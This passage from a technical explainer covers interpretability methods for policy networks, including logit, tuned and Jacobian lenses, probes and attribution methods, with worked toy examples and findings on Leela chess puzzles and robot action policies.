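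Sandmann and colleagues therefore set the outputs of the later attention and feed-forward sublayers to zero, but let the vector pass through the remaining normalisations. These use the mean and standard deviation of the cut-down vector, and keep their learned scales. (The factor α then has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.)

Each normalisation also adds a learned constant, which is harder to classify. It could be part of the change of coordinates, which the lens should keep, or a contribution from the later layer, which the lens should remove. Sandmann and colleagues remove it, but keeping it changes the share of chess puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer, so their results don't depend much on this choice. They also avoid trained lenses, because those learn to reproduce the final output and would tend to hide the disagreements they were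 looking for.

### How the readings change with depth

To test whether the readings were meaningful, Sandmann and colleagues turned each one into a chess player that always chose that reading's top move. In a tournament, each pair of players played 200 openings from both sides. The results are in Elo, a rating scale on which a 400-point advantage predicts a score of about 91%.

| Layers completed | Elo |
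|---|---|
| 0 (input only) | 351 |
| 1 | 609 |
| 6 | 993 |
| 11 | 1082 |
| 12 | 1117 |
| 13 | 1356 |
| 14 | 1670 |
| 15 (full network) | 2268 |

Strength rises quickly over the first six layers, gains only 124 points over the next six, and then gains 1,151 over the last three. Bots on the chess site Lichess, each playing one layer's moves, showed a similar pattern. Meaningless readings would not improve so consistently, so the lens is reading something about chess. But a layer with a low rating may still hold information that the head can't read.

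The median entropy of the readings stays nearly flat across layers, so the probabilities are about as concentrated in early layers as in late ones. Kendall's τ compares how two lists rank each pair of moves, giving 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The τ between the intermediate and final rankings starts slightly negative, stays low through most of the network and rises sharply in the last few layers.

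In *interpreting GPT*, GPT-2's later layers mostly refined an earlier guess, whereas Leela's seem to replace one set of preferences with another. The flat entropy and unrelated rankings wouldn't be convincing evidence of this without the tournament, because they could also appear if the intermediate layers used different coordinates from the final layer.

In one puzzle, a forced checkmate in two moves, the most probable move changes several times across the layers. At the input, most of the probability is on queen moves. The first layers shift it toward captures. After seven layers, the top move is the correct one, a knight sacrifice, at 27%. A losing queen check overtakes it and reaches 49% after ten layers, and a rook move leads with 52% after thirteen. The knight sacrifice then leads again, with 49% after fourteen layers and 88% in the final output.

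### Puzzles solved midway and then lost

A correct move that disappears in later layers doesn't always return. The full network solved 88.6% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one clearly best line of play. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the full network failed it but an earlier layer's reading contained the solution. Their figures imply roughly 450 forgotten puzzles, or about two-fifths of the failures. They also found forgotten puzzles in the other Leela networks they tried.

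In one forgotten puzzle, another mate in two, the solution is a queen capture with check. This move ranks first in every reading from the first layer to the fourteenth, and its probability reaches 88% after thirteen layers. The probability then falls to 31% and finally to 6%, and the top move in the final output is a quiet queen move at 37%.

A count of such puzzles is weak evidence on its own. A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, and if 14 layers each picked independently at random among 35 of them, at least one would be right about a third of the time. The layers' readings aren't independent, but they do have biases. After a single layer, they tend to favour captures in general, so an early reading can be right just because the correct move is a capture. In the example, the correct capture already had 46% at that point.

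Sandmann and colleagues therefore checked whether the network had looked ahead. From about 900,000 puzzles, they selected 8,648 forgotten puzzles whose solutions needed more than one move. In each, a weaker network gave the first move less than 5% probability, and Leela found the follow-up moves once the first had been played. They then repeated tests, including activation patching, that Jenner and colleagues had used to show that the network represents future moves in puzzles it solves. The results were similar, though somewhat weaker. In 86% of the puzzles tested, patching the destination squares of the player's later moves affected the first move's score more than patching almost any random square did. Trained classifiers could recover the player's second move from the activations with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

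The most direct test involved an attention head that carries information from the second move's destination square back to the first move's. Its attention pattern has 4,096 entries, one for each pair of squares. Sandmann and colleagues set only the entry linking those two squares to zero and read the policy after the fourteenth layer. They tested 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the policy at that layer originally ranked the correct move first. The correct move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they set all the other entries to zero instead. Also zeroing the matching entry in a second head raised the rate from 29.9% to 44.4%.

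The midway answer therefore depended on looking ahead in at least that share of these puzzles. The true share could be higher because the information can take other routes. But more than half of the answers remained after the cut, and some of those may come from a general preference for checks and captures.

These tests may also explain the flat stretch in the tournament results. The move head scores a first move using only that move's two squares. Information stored on the destination square of a later move can't affect that score until attention carries it to those two squares, and the patching results suggest that this happens late. So the middle layers may be doing useful computation that the lens can't show.

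### What the last layer changes

Most of the forgetting happens in the final feed-forward sublayer, since 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles are still solved after the last attention sublayer. The lost solutions are mostly aggressive. In the set of 8,648 puzzles, 87% of the solutions involve a sacrifice and 77% begin with a check, but the network plays a quiet move instead in 68% of cases.

The training objective doesn't explain this. Leela's network learns to predict how often its search visits each move. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles and found that it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. The reading after the fourteenth layer was closer to the search's visit distribution than the final output was in 77.5% of the puzzles. In most of these puzzles, the last layer therefore makes the prediction worse by the network's own training objective, although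 it adds about 600 Elo points in ordinary play.

To find out what the late layers prefer, Sandmann and colleagues used hand-written measures from an old version of the chess engine Stockfish, such as king safety and the opponent's threats. For each measure c and layer ℓ, they calculated the average change that the layer's reading would produce:

Δc_ℓ = Σ P_ℓ(m) × [c(position after m) − c(position before m)],

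where the sum runs over the legal moves m. On 10,000 positions from ordinary games, the late layers put more weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and less on creating threats.

They then tested this explanation by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations. They built the vector by taking the gradient of the full network's Δc with respect to one layer's activations and averaging it over ordinary positions. Steering worked best when it reduced the weight on the opponent's threats after the fourteenth layer, using a vector half as long as a typical activation. With the strength chosen on half of the puzzles, the solve rate on the other half rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The same vector recovered 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles. Random directions helped much less.

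This supports the idea that a preference for safe play pushes out the correct move, but steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, and it made the network fail 129 that it had been getting right. Nearly all the forgotten solutions begin with a capture, check or sacrifice, so making the network play more boldly will help on almost any set of tactical puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues found that bolder play explains part of the effect, but that steering on the opponent's threats worked better than bolder play alone would predict.

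Steering early in the network gives better evidence. Steering at the third layer towards attacking the opponent's king left the readings for the recovered puzzles close to normal through the middle layers. About three quarters of the gain in the correct move's log-odds appeared in the final layer. The early steering seems to have weakened the final layer's correction more than it improved the solution.

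Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) found in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that a larger Leela network ranked the solution second in 71% of the puzzles it failed. They describe the late change as a re-ranking that leaves the move available. Further self-play training raised puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 94.9%, but recovered no puzzle whose solution had started with a probability below about 5%. However, the 71% covers all failures, including any that no earlier layer had solved, and Miłosz and colleagues only conjecture that a late override causes these failures in this network.

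### Whether a reading is a belief

Saying that Leela found the checkmate and then changed its mind treats the lens readings as beliefs. This usage goes back to *interpreting GPT*, which describes the lens as showing what GPT "believes" after each step, but warns that it shows only some of what is going on. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* also calls its readings beliefs, and uses shifts in them to choose where to branch during training. *PatchLens* (2026), an interpretability tool for non-experts, more cautiously describes a reading as what the model would choose if it had to commit at that layer, not as what it will say.

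The experiments on Leela give some support to the stronger view. In many forgotten puzzles, the midway answer depended on a specific computation about future moves, and the network returned to that answer when steering weakened a competing preference. The midway answer was therefore more than an artifact of applying the head too early. Language models can also lose correct answers. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the logit lens to trace where a model suppresses the right answer to a character-counting question. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) examines eight models that process text, images and sound. In five of them, the correct answer was readable at intermediate layers and then faded in later ones.

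However, an intermediate vector is unfinished, and later layers may always correct it in the same way. If component B in the toy policy subtracts 1 from h1 in every situation, the reading after A will always overstate the preference for left, and it would be wrong to say that the agent was confident and then had doubts. Leela's last layers may be doing something similar, since their shift towards safe play appears in ordinary positions as well as in puzzles. On this view, the fourteenth layer's output favours aggressive moves too strongly, and the later correction usually helps but sometimes shifts the policy away from the right move.

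The network's value head estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss, and its estimates also fit poorly with the idea that the network represented these positions as winning. Sandmann and colleagues found that its average win probability at the start of the forgotten puzzles was only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% for solved puzzles. After the correct move, the average for the forgotten puzzles rose to 75.6%. In the forgotten mate in two, the win probability rose from 1.4% to 99.8%. The value head reads the final vectors, so the last layer may have already removed the evidence of a win. Applying the value head to the intermediate layers would help test this, because a representation of winning should affect more than one output.

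Uninformative readings are even harder to interpret than informative ones, and they are poor evidence that a network hasn't decided yet. In the other three models in *Senses Wide Shut*, the lens showed almost nothing at any layer, even though trained classifiers recovered the relevant information with 83–99% accuracy. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that a trained lens revealed a language model's computation about six layers earlier than the ordinary lens did.

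It is safest to describe a reading literally, as the action the policy would choose if the later layers added nothing. Calling it a belief requires evidence that the policy worked out the choice from the current situation and that later layers can use it. Cutting Leela's attention entry gave evidence of the first in some puzzles, and steering gave weaker evidence of the second.

These checks matter even more for agents with few actions to choose from. A trunk with four blocks gives four readings before the final one, and four random guesses among left, stay and right would include the correct move 80% of the time. Before concluding that such an agent computed the right action and then discarded it, an analyst should check how often the same layer gives that action when it would be wrong.

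## Reading intermediate layers when the head is continuous or not linear

A chess network scores every legal move, so each lens reading is a ranked list, and an analyst can track the right move's rank across layers. A continuous head doesn't give a ranked list. Applied to an intermediate layer, a Gaussian head gives a mean and a spread for each action component, in units such as degrees or newton-metres. The mean doesn't show which alternatives were likely. If it is zero for a camera turn, the policy may favour going straight, or it may be averaging a left turn and a right turn. Final outputs can have the same problem. According to *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026), robot policies that regress their actions tend to average several valid behaviours into a hesitant or infeasible one.

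The spread sometimes helps separate these cases, since an undecided policy should have a wide one. But if the spreads are learned constants, as in CraftJarvis' Gaussian head, the lens gives the same spread at every layer.

### Distances instead of rankings

An analyst can still measure how far each layer's mean is from the final action, one component at a time. This distance needs a baseline. A layer that contributes nothing specific to the situation may still give something like the policy's average action, which will look accurate whenever the agent does something ordinary. A fairer score is

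R² = 1 − Σ(a − â)² / Σ(a − ā)²,

where a is the final action, â is the layer's reading, ā is the average action, and the sums run over many timesteps. A score of 1 means that the layer already gives the final action, and 0 means that it does no better than the average. A lens reading in the wrong coordinates can score far below 0.

Squashing functions distort these distances. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes a policy that samples z from a Gaussian and outputs m + d · tanh(z), where m is the midpoint of the allowed range and d is half its width. Suppose the toy policy has a third head that turns the camera by up to 30 degrees either way, with a mean of 2h1 before squashing.

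| Read after | Mean before squashing | Turn in degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 0 | 0 |
| Component A | 4 | 29.98 |
| Component B | 2 | 28.92 |

Before squashing, the first two readings are both 2 away from the final value. In degrees, the first is 28.9 away and the second only 1.1. Degrees better show what the agent would do, but the values before squashing also show changes that the tanh hides. The squashed mean also differs from the average action. With a spread of 1 before squashing, the average turn after component B is about 25.9 degrees, because the tanh compresses the upper half of the distribution more than the lower half.

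The Kullback–Leibler divergence does not require choosing a unit. Squashing two distributions with the same function leaves the divergence between them unchanged, because the corrections to their log-densities cancel.

Many robot policies also rescale their actions. *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026) describes a typical setup with seven numbers per step: three for moving the robot's hand, three for rotating it, and one for the gripper. Each is scaled so that the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data become −1 and 1, and the policy reverses the scaling before it acts. A distance in these units measures each change relative to how much that component varied in the training data, so distances can't be compared directly between policies trained on different data. Averaging over the seven numbers also hides which ones changed. A gripper command that goes from −1 to 1 adds as much squared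 distance as changes of 0.82 in all six other numbers together.

### Heads with several layers

OpenVLA-OFT, the robot policy in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), computes continuous actions from a language model's final vectors. Its head is a four-layer network of ReLUs, units that pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. There are two ways to apply such a head to an earlier layer. The analyst can run the whole head on the earlier vector, or use a linear approximation around the final one:

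head(r_ℓ) ≈ head(r_L) + G · (r_ℓ − r_L),

where r_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, r_L is the final vector, and G contains the derivatives of the head's outputs at r_L. The approximation is convenient because an analyst can split it into contributions from individual components. It is only reliable near the final vector, though, and early vectors can be far away.

Suppose the toy policy's turn is 10 · max(0, h2) degrees. The final vector has h2 = 1, which gives a turn of 10 degrees. After component A, h2 is −1. The whole head gives a turn of 0 degrees, while the linear approximation gives −10, which this head can never output.

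The error also varies between networks. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* compared activation patching with a gradient-based estimate that takes less compute. The estimates closely tracked the real effects in one robot policy, GR00T N1.7, but not in another, π0.5. The gradients pass through many layers of a flow-matching module, so this result doesn't show how a small regression head would behave, but it is a good reason to check a linear lens against the whole head.

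Running the whole head on an intermediate layer's vector still shows what the policy would do if it stopped at that layer. But the head was trained only on final-layer vectors, and a nonlinear head may respond arbitrarily to any others. The coda lens, a similar method for language models, shows how much this can matter. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Huginn-3.5B. This model runs two opening blocks, then the same four blocks repeatedly (16 times in most of the paper's experiments), and then two final blocks, called the coda, that prepare the result for the output layer. The coda lens runs an intermediate vector through the coda and the output layer, while the logit lens skips the coda.

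On 100 arithmetic questions, the better lens depended on the block. After the fourth repeated block, nearly all of the coda lens's top five tokens were digits or other beginnings of numbers, while the logit lens gave words such as "friendships". After the first block, the logit lens gave mostly numbers and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". Lu and colleagues conclude that an analyst has to check a lens at each layer.

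The architecture helps to explain this. The coda normally receives the output of the fourth block, so its reading there is exactly what Huginn would output if it stopped after that round. (The same would be true of agents that repeat their layers within a timestep, as some trained on the puzzle game Sokoban do.) After the other three blocks, the lens gives the coda a kind of input it never receives in normal use. The same is true of a multi-layer head in an ordinary policy when the lens applies it to any layer before the last. Comparing each layer's readings with the average action, as in the R² score above, is a simple first check.

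### Training a map from each layer

In most convolutional and plain feed-forward trunks, the layers differ in size or don't share coordinates, so the action lens doesn't work on them. The analyst then needs a map from each layer to the final layer, and the tuned lens is a standard way to train that map.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) developed the method for language models in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They keep the network fixed and give each layer its own matrix A_ℓ and vector b_ℓ. The lens computes A_ℓ r_ℓ + b_ℓ and passes the result through the usual final normalisation and output layer. They train A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the average divergence between the network's final distribution and the lens's. The vector makes up for what later layers add on average, and the matrix corrects for changes in coordinates.

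These corrections can be large. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues averaged the logit lens's predictions over many tokens and compared them with the average final output. The two differed by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the logit lens systematically gave some tokens too much probability and others too little. The tuned lens had much less of this bias.

For a factorised policy, the training loss becomes a sum over the heads:

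L_ℓ = E_s [ Σ_h KL( π_h(·|s) ‖ π_{h,ℓ}(·|s) ) ],

where π_h is head h's final distribution and π_{h,ℓ} is what the same head gives for the mapped vector. This sum is exactly the divergence between the two joint distributions. For a Gaussian component with final mean μ and spread σ, and lens mean μ_ℓ and spread σ_ℓ, the term is

log(σ_ℓ/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ_ℓ)²) / (2σ_ℓ²) − ½.

Divergences have no units, so the analyst can add discrete and continuous components without rescaling them. Components with a small spread can still dominate the loss. If a Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the lens misses its mean by 0.1, that component adds 50 to the loss. If a three-way movement head is evenly split and the lens gives the options 90%, 9% and 1%, that component adds only about 1.27, so training on the sum would do little to correct the error. Training a separate map for each head avoids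 this problem.

VPT needs another adjustment because the agent ignores its camera head when the camera switch is off. Multiplying the camera term by the probability that the switch is on makes the loss match the divergence between the actions the agent actually takes. A head that outputs a single value instead of a distribution has no divergence, so the analyst must use a squared or absolute error and choose the units.

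The size of the map can be a problem. VPT's flattened image features have 131,072 numbers and its final vector has 4,096, so a full matrix between them would have about 537 million weights, more than the whole agent. Belrose and colleagues point out that a map takes fewer resources to train than a new output layer for a language model, because the vocabulary is much larger than the vector. The reverse is true for many policies. With a vector of 4,096 numbers and seven outputs, a map between layers has about 16.8 million weights, while a direct linear readout has fewer than 29,000.

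Keeping a small linear head fixed also does little to constrain the lens. If the head has seven linearly independent rows, A_ℓ and the head together can produce any linear seven-output readout of the earlier layer. Apart from the effect of normalisation, a tuned lens on such a policy is therefore a linear probe trained to reproduce the policy's output.

The tuned lens therefore shows how well an analyst can predict the network's eventual output from an intermediate vector, not what the network would do if it stopped there. But Belrose and colleagues found that the lens relies on much the same information as the network. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they removed directions from the vector one at a time, and the effects on the lens and on the network's output had a rank correlation of 0.89. This makes the lens more credible for language models, but an analyst would have to repeat the test on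 a policy.

### A lens from the average Jacobian

A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output. Anthropic introduced a lens based on it in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, the method computes how small changes in the intermediate vector affect the final vector, at the same token position and all later ones. It averages these Jacobians over positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J_ℓ, and then reads

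softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ r_ℓ)),

where W is the output layer. The ordinary logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves the vector unchanged.

The three lenses can disagree even in the toy policy. After component A, h1 is 2, and component B lowers it to 1. B might subtract 1 in every situation, or it might halve h1. The table gives each lens's P(left) after A, with the tuned lens trained on many situations.

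| What B does | Action lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always subtracts 1 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| Subtracts half of h1 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.665 |

The tuned lens accounts for B's contribution in both cases. The Jacobian lens includes B's response to h1 but leaves out a constant that B would add regardless of h1. Anthropic's paper criticises the tuned lens for being correlational and tending to skip ahead to the output, which hides the intermediate steps of a computation. The Jacobian lens instead measures the average effect on the output of a small change along a vector. This effect is causal, but it doesn't predict what the network will do in the current situation.

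The evidence for the Jacobian lens is mixed. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they replaced the chosen item's lens direction with another item's, the new item reached the top five outputs in 88% of trials. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, accepts the main claims and calls the lens useful but limited. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* found that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Improvement is hard to show on GPT-2 because, as Belrose and colleagues note, the logit lens already works reasonably well there.

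For a policy, the Jacobian lens has a practical advantage. A Jacobian can connect layers of different sizes, so the method works on convolutional trunks without any training. With a continuous head, an analyst can differentiate the action directly, which takes one backward pass per action component. The reading also needs a reference point, because derivatives describe changes and not absolute values:

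â = ā + G_ℓ · (r_ℓ − r̄_ℓ),

where G_ℓ is the average derivative of the action with respect to layer ℓ, and r̄_ℓ is that layer's average vector.

Other advantages may not carry over. In a language model, the lens can reveal concepts that the model is using but is not about to output, while an action head has no entries for such concepts. Averaging across situations can also cancel effects that depend on the situation. If a feature makes an agent turn left when its path is blocked on the right, and right when its path is blocked on the left, its average effect could be zero even though it controls every turn.

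### Probing for the action

A regression probe does not use the policy's head. The analyst records a layer's vectors, fits a linear model that predicts the action from them, and calculates R² on held-out data. Holding out whole episodes is safer than holding out random frames, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

*TDHook* (Poupart, 2025), a software library for interpretability, demonstrates this on a small reinforcement-learning agent that balances two linked poles on a moving cart. The agent has separate networks for choosing actions and estimating future reward, each with six hidden layers of 32 units. Poupart trained a linear probe at each layer of both networks to predict the agent's action, and compared the results with a probe on the raw observations.

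Probes on the policy network's layers had higher R² scores than probes on the value network's layers, but both scored higher than probes on the raw observations. R² fell in the policy network's last layers. In the last layers of the value network, the probes overfitted their training data and could no longer recover the action.

The action can be partly decoded from the value network, even though that network has no connection to the action output and so cannot influence the action at that timestep. This is presumably because estimating future reward requires some of the same features of the poles' motion. A high R² therefore shows that information about the action is available in a network, but doesn't show that the network helps choose the action.

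Poupart attributes the decline in the policy network to compression and the randomness of sampled actions. Randomness alone can't explain a decline with depth, because it lowers the maximum R² equally at every layer. In a plain Gaussian policy with a linear head, the best prediction of a sampled action is the mean, which is an exact linear function of the last hidden layer. With enough data, a probe on that layer should do at least as well as a probe on any earlier one. The decline could come from the fitting procedure or from a squashing function between the Gaussian and the action. Probing for the mean instead of the sampled action would remove the noise and help identify the cause.

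The choice of target matters in other studies too. *UniLAP* (2026) fits a linear probe from a robot policy's internal plan to the actions recorded in three datasets. The probe recovers 62.4% of a reference model's R² on one dataset and 56.5% on another, and matches the reference model on the third. These scores measure how well the probe predicts the demonstrator's action, which may differ from the action the policy would take. Belrose and colleagues train their lens to match the network's own output, partly because a probe trained on correct answers can learn things the network hasn't computed.

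An intervention can test whether the policy uses what a probe finds. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) fit a separate probe for each action dimension, then remove the probe's direction from the activations. If the action changes, the policy was using something along that direction.

### Action lenses on robot policies

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, applied an action lens to four robot policies that output continuous actions to find out why the policies often ignore a changed instruction. When an instruction named a different object in the same simulated scene, the robots still went for the original object in 86.5–98.3% of trials and for the new one in 0.5–13.0%.

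For each policy, they recorded one successful episode and replayed its inputs with altered instructions. The alterations were a noun for something not in the scene, the name of another visible object, or a random sentence. The images, the robot's state and the random noise stayed the same, and the robot didn't carry out the new actions. At each layer, they applied the policy's own output operations and measured

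D = average of (â_altered − â_original)²

over the seven action coordinates and all the future steps the policy plans at once, in normalised units.

Overall, in all four policies, instructions with absent nouns changed the intermediate actions least, those naming other visible objects changed them more, and random sentences changed them most. The differences generally grew later in the computation, though they varied across layers and policies. The instructions therefore affected how the policies computed the action, even though they rarely redirected the robot.

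Jiang and colleagues warn that these readings are diagnostics of the internal representations, not calibrated predictions of the actions the robot would take. Comparing pairs cancels a constant error in the lens, but not an error of scale. They also note that D doesn't measure whether an action moved towards the newly named object. Projecting the change in action onto the difference between the original action and one that reaches for the new object would measure this.

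The result carries over only in part to policies that choose an action in one pass. All four policies start from random noise and refine the action over several passes (four in GR00T N1.7, ten in the others). At each pass, the lens reads a proposed adjustment and adds it to the current noisy action. After the first pass, the original and altered runs have different noisy actions, so some of the growth in D may come from earlier differences accumulating. The scale of D also depends on the number of passes. If the passes are equal in size, the same difference in the first adjustment gives a D about six times as large with four passes as with ten.

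A one-pass regression head avoids these complications, but no published study appears to have applied an action lens to a robot policy that has such a head. The closest study, by Grant and colleagues, includes OpenVLA-OFT but uses probes and interventions instead of a lens. OpenVLA-OFT would be a good first test because its language model keeps the same vector size from layer to layer, so an analyst could run the four-layer head on every layer without training anything. The analyst could then check the readings against the average action and a tuned lens.

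## Attributing each action component to parts of the network

Lens readings are running totals. In the toy policy, they show that the preference for left rises after component A and falls after component B. But when a layer contains many attention heads, they don't show which head caused the change. Direct attribution divides the final score among the components. In a policy with several action heads, each component gets a separate score for each action head.

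### A table of components and heads

Suppose the trunk's final vector is a sum of contributions c_j, and head h has weights W_h and constants b_h. Its logits are

z_h = W_h Σ_j c_j + b_h = Σ_j W_h c_j + b_h,

so component j adds W_h c_j to them. To explain a choice between two options, the analyst subtracts one option's row of weights from the other's. This gives a direction d_h, and the component's score is d_h · c_j. In the toy policy, the direction for left minus right is (2, 0), and the direction for fire minus hold is (1, 1).

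| Component | Left minus right | Fire minus hold | Sum over heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| A | +4 | +2 | +6 |
| B | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The totals for the two heads match the logit differences of the real output. The last column splits the log-odds of "left and fire" against "right and hold" among the parts of the network, but B and the embedding have the same score there. The embedding has no effect on movement, whereas B pushes the agent away from left and towards firing, and these two effects partly cancel.

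Cancellation can also happen within a single entry. In a language-model example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the final layer adds 0.7 to the difference between two logits. When the paper splits that layer into features, the ones related to verifying and checking add 3.5, and other features offset most of it. A table of whole layers can therefore miss large effects that a table of attention heads or features would show.

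*Decision Transformer Interpretability* applies direct attribution to a small policy with one action head. The agent turns or moves forward on a grid with moving obstacles, and its decision transformer has one layer with two attention heads. Joseph removed the normalisation before training so that the logits would split exactly into contributions from each component, and used the forward logit minus the right logit as the target. Calculated from the input weights for the square ahead, the embedding's contribution to this difference is about −3.17 for a wall, +0.14 for an obstacle and +1.42 for the goal. The embedding therefore discourages walking into walls but not into obstacles. Ablating one attention head made the agent hit obstacles even when its target reward was high, which suggests that this head is responsible for avoiding them. Joseph describes the analysis as a proof of concept.

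### Shared and specialised components

A component can score on two heads because it writes two different pieces of information, or because both heads read the same direction. Comparing the heads' weight directions helps distinguish these cases. In the toy policy, the heads' weights are (2, 0) and (1, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so the heads overlap considerably. Component A writes only to h1 but affects both heads because both use h1.

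A component that affects only firing must write along (0, 1), and one that affects only movement must write along (1, −1), which leaves h1 + h2 unchanged. If the two heads' directions were identical, any component that affected one head would also affect the other. A component that affected two heads with perpendicular directions would have to write partly along each.

A head with K options has up to K − 1 independent logit differences. VPT's camera head has 121 options, so it can respond to at most 120 of the 4,096 dimensions in the larger model's final vector. The button head has 8,641 options, more than the vector has dimensions, so it may respond to every direction. Comparing specific choices, such as forward against back with the other keys held fixed, is therefore more useful than asking whether a component affects the button head at all.

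The analyst needs to average scores over many timesteps, because a part of the network may affect movement in one situation and firing in another. Positive and negative scores can cancel, so it is better to average their absolute values. Subtracting each part's average output before scoring removes its constant contribution, which helps set general habits but doesn't explain why the agent's actions vary between situations.

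### Normalisation, hidden layers and the value head

The split stays exact for a given input if the final normalisation divides the vector by its root mean square ρ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γ. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) writes it out for a language model. For head h of a policy, the equivalent is

logit difference = Σ_j (γ ⊙ d_h) · c_j / ρ,

plus any difference between the head's constants, where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. If all the heads share one normalisation, ρ changes every entry in the table by the same factor. In the toy policy, the final vector (1, 1) has a root mean square of 1, so adding this normalisation with a gain of 1 wouldn't change the table.

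Recomputing ρ would change the measured effect of removing a component. Without B, the vector is (2, −1) and ρ is 1.58, so the left-minus-right difference becomes 2.53 instead of 4, and the fire-minus-hold difference becomes 0.63 instead of 1. B's effect is therefore −0.53 on movement, compared with −2 in the table, and +1.37 on firing, compared with +1.

This discrepancy can be large in real networks. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared direct attribution with the effect of subtracting an attention head's output and recomputing the final normalisation. In GPT-2 small, the average error was 49% of the average effect. They then replaced each normalisation layer's varying scale with a constant, one layer at a time, and fine-tuned the model to adapt. The error fell to zero, but the model became slightly worse at predicting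 text. They attributed single logits, so the error for logit differences could be larger or smaller.

Gradients include the same rescaling, so *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) treats the scale as a constant when computing them. This measures what a component writes to the output, excluding its effect on the scaling of other components.

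A hidden layer inside an action head is a bigger problem. The toy camera head turns by 10 · max(0, h2) degrees, which is 10 degrees for the final vector. Holding the ReLU in its current "on" state attributes −10 degrees to the embedding, 0 to A and +20 to B. But removing B reduces h2 to −1 and the turn to 0, a change of only 10 degrees. Multiplying two vectors can also prevent a simple split. Leela's move head does this, so even without its nonlinear layer, each move's score would split into contributions from pairs of components rather than single ones.

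Many agents also have a value head, which estimates future reward from the same trunk. This head adds another column to the table. In a standard actor-critic agent, the value estimate doesn't affect the action at that timestep, so an analyst shouldn't add its scores to the action scores. If the toy policy's value estimate were h2, the embedding, A and B would score −1, 0 and +2, so A, which contributes most to both action choices, would contribute nothing directly to the value.

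### Gradients need one target at a time

The simplest gradient method multiplies a component's output by the derivative of the target with respect to that output. This gives the same result as direct attribution for a linear head, but it can be misleading for a nonlinear one. The toy camera head that turns by 30 · tanh(2h1) degrees turns 28.9 degrees when h1 is 1. The tanh is almost flat there, so the gradient method attributes only 4.2 degrees to h1.

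Integrated gradients averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual vector x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), so with a baseline of zero, h1 receives the full 28.9 degrees. Dividing this between the components gives A +57.8 degrees and B −28.9 degrees. A's score exceeds the head's 30-degree limit, so it is a share of the calculation, not an angle the agent could turn.

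The scores also depend on the baseline. With the ReLU camera head, B scores 20 when starting from zero but only 10 when starting from the embedding, because the first half of B's contribution only brings h2 up to zero. For a policy, the average vector over many timesteps is a reasonable baseline, since the scores then help explain why the agent is doing something different from usual.

Both methods need a scalar target because an ordinary backward pass returns only a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, and each row corresponds to one output. Weighting every output by 1 would bring back the cancellation in the table's last column, so explaining eight action components separately requires eight targets. With 50 steps along each path, integrated gradients needs 400 gradient evaluations, though software can batch them. Poupart points out that Captum, a widely used attribution library, takes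 gradients only of scalars, and reports that TDHook can run multi-target integrated gradients up to twice as fast.

Poupart also uses TDHook to make separate maps for the move head and win-draw-loss head of Maia-1900, another human-like chess network. The two heads share a trunk. In the example position, Black can force mate in two by checking the king with a rook, then mating with the rook protected by a bishop. The gradient of the best move's logit is positive on the rook and bishop and negative on White's king. The gradient of the win probability is strongly positive on the attacking pieces and on White's queen, which a knight could capture. It is negative on Black's own king and pawn, which Poupart interprets as weak points.

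Adding the two targets would mix the queen's role in the win estimate into the explanation of the rook move. But this is only one position, and Poupart scales each map by its own maximum, so the colours can't show which head depends more on a piece. The move map also uses a single logit rather than a difference between logits.

These maps assign credit to input squares, but the same calculation works at a hidden layer. *Understanding RL Vision* used it to attribute the value estimate of an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game. The paper grouped the hidden features, found some that detect objects in the game, and showed whether each raised or lowered the estimate.

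### Shapley values and "multi-action" policies

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In a network, a component's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over every order in which the components could join. If absent components count as zero, Shapley values for a linear head equal direct attribution, because each component adds the same amount in every order. For the ReLU camera head, the Shapley values are −5 for the embedding, 0 for A and +15 for B, which differ from both integrated-gradients results.

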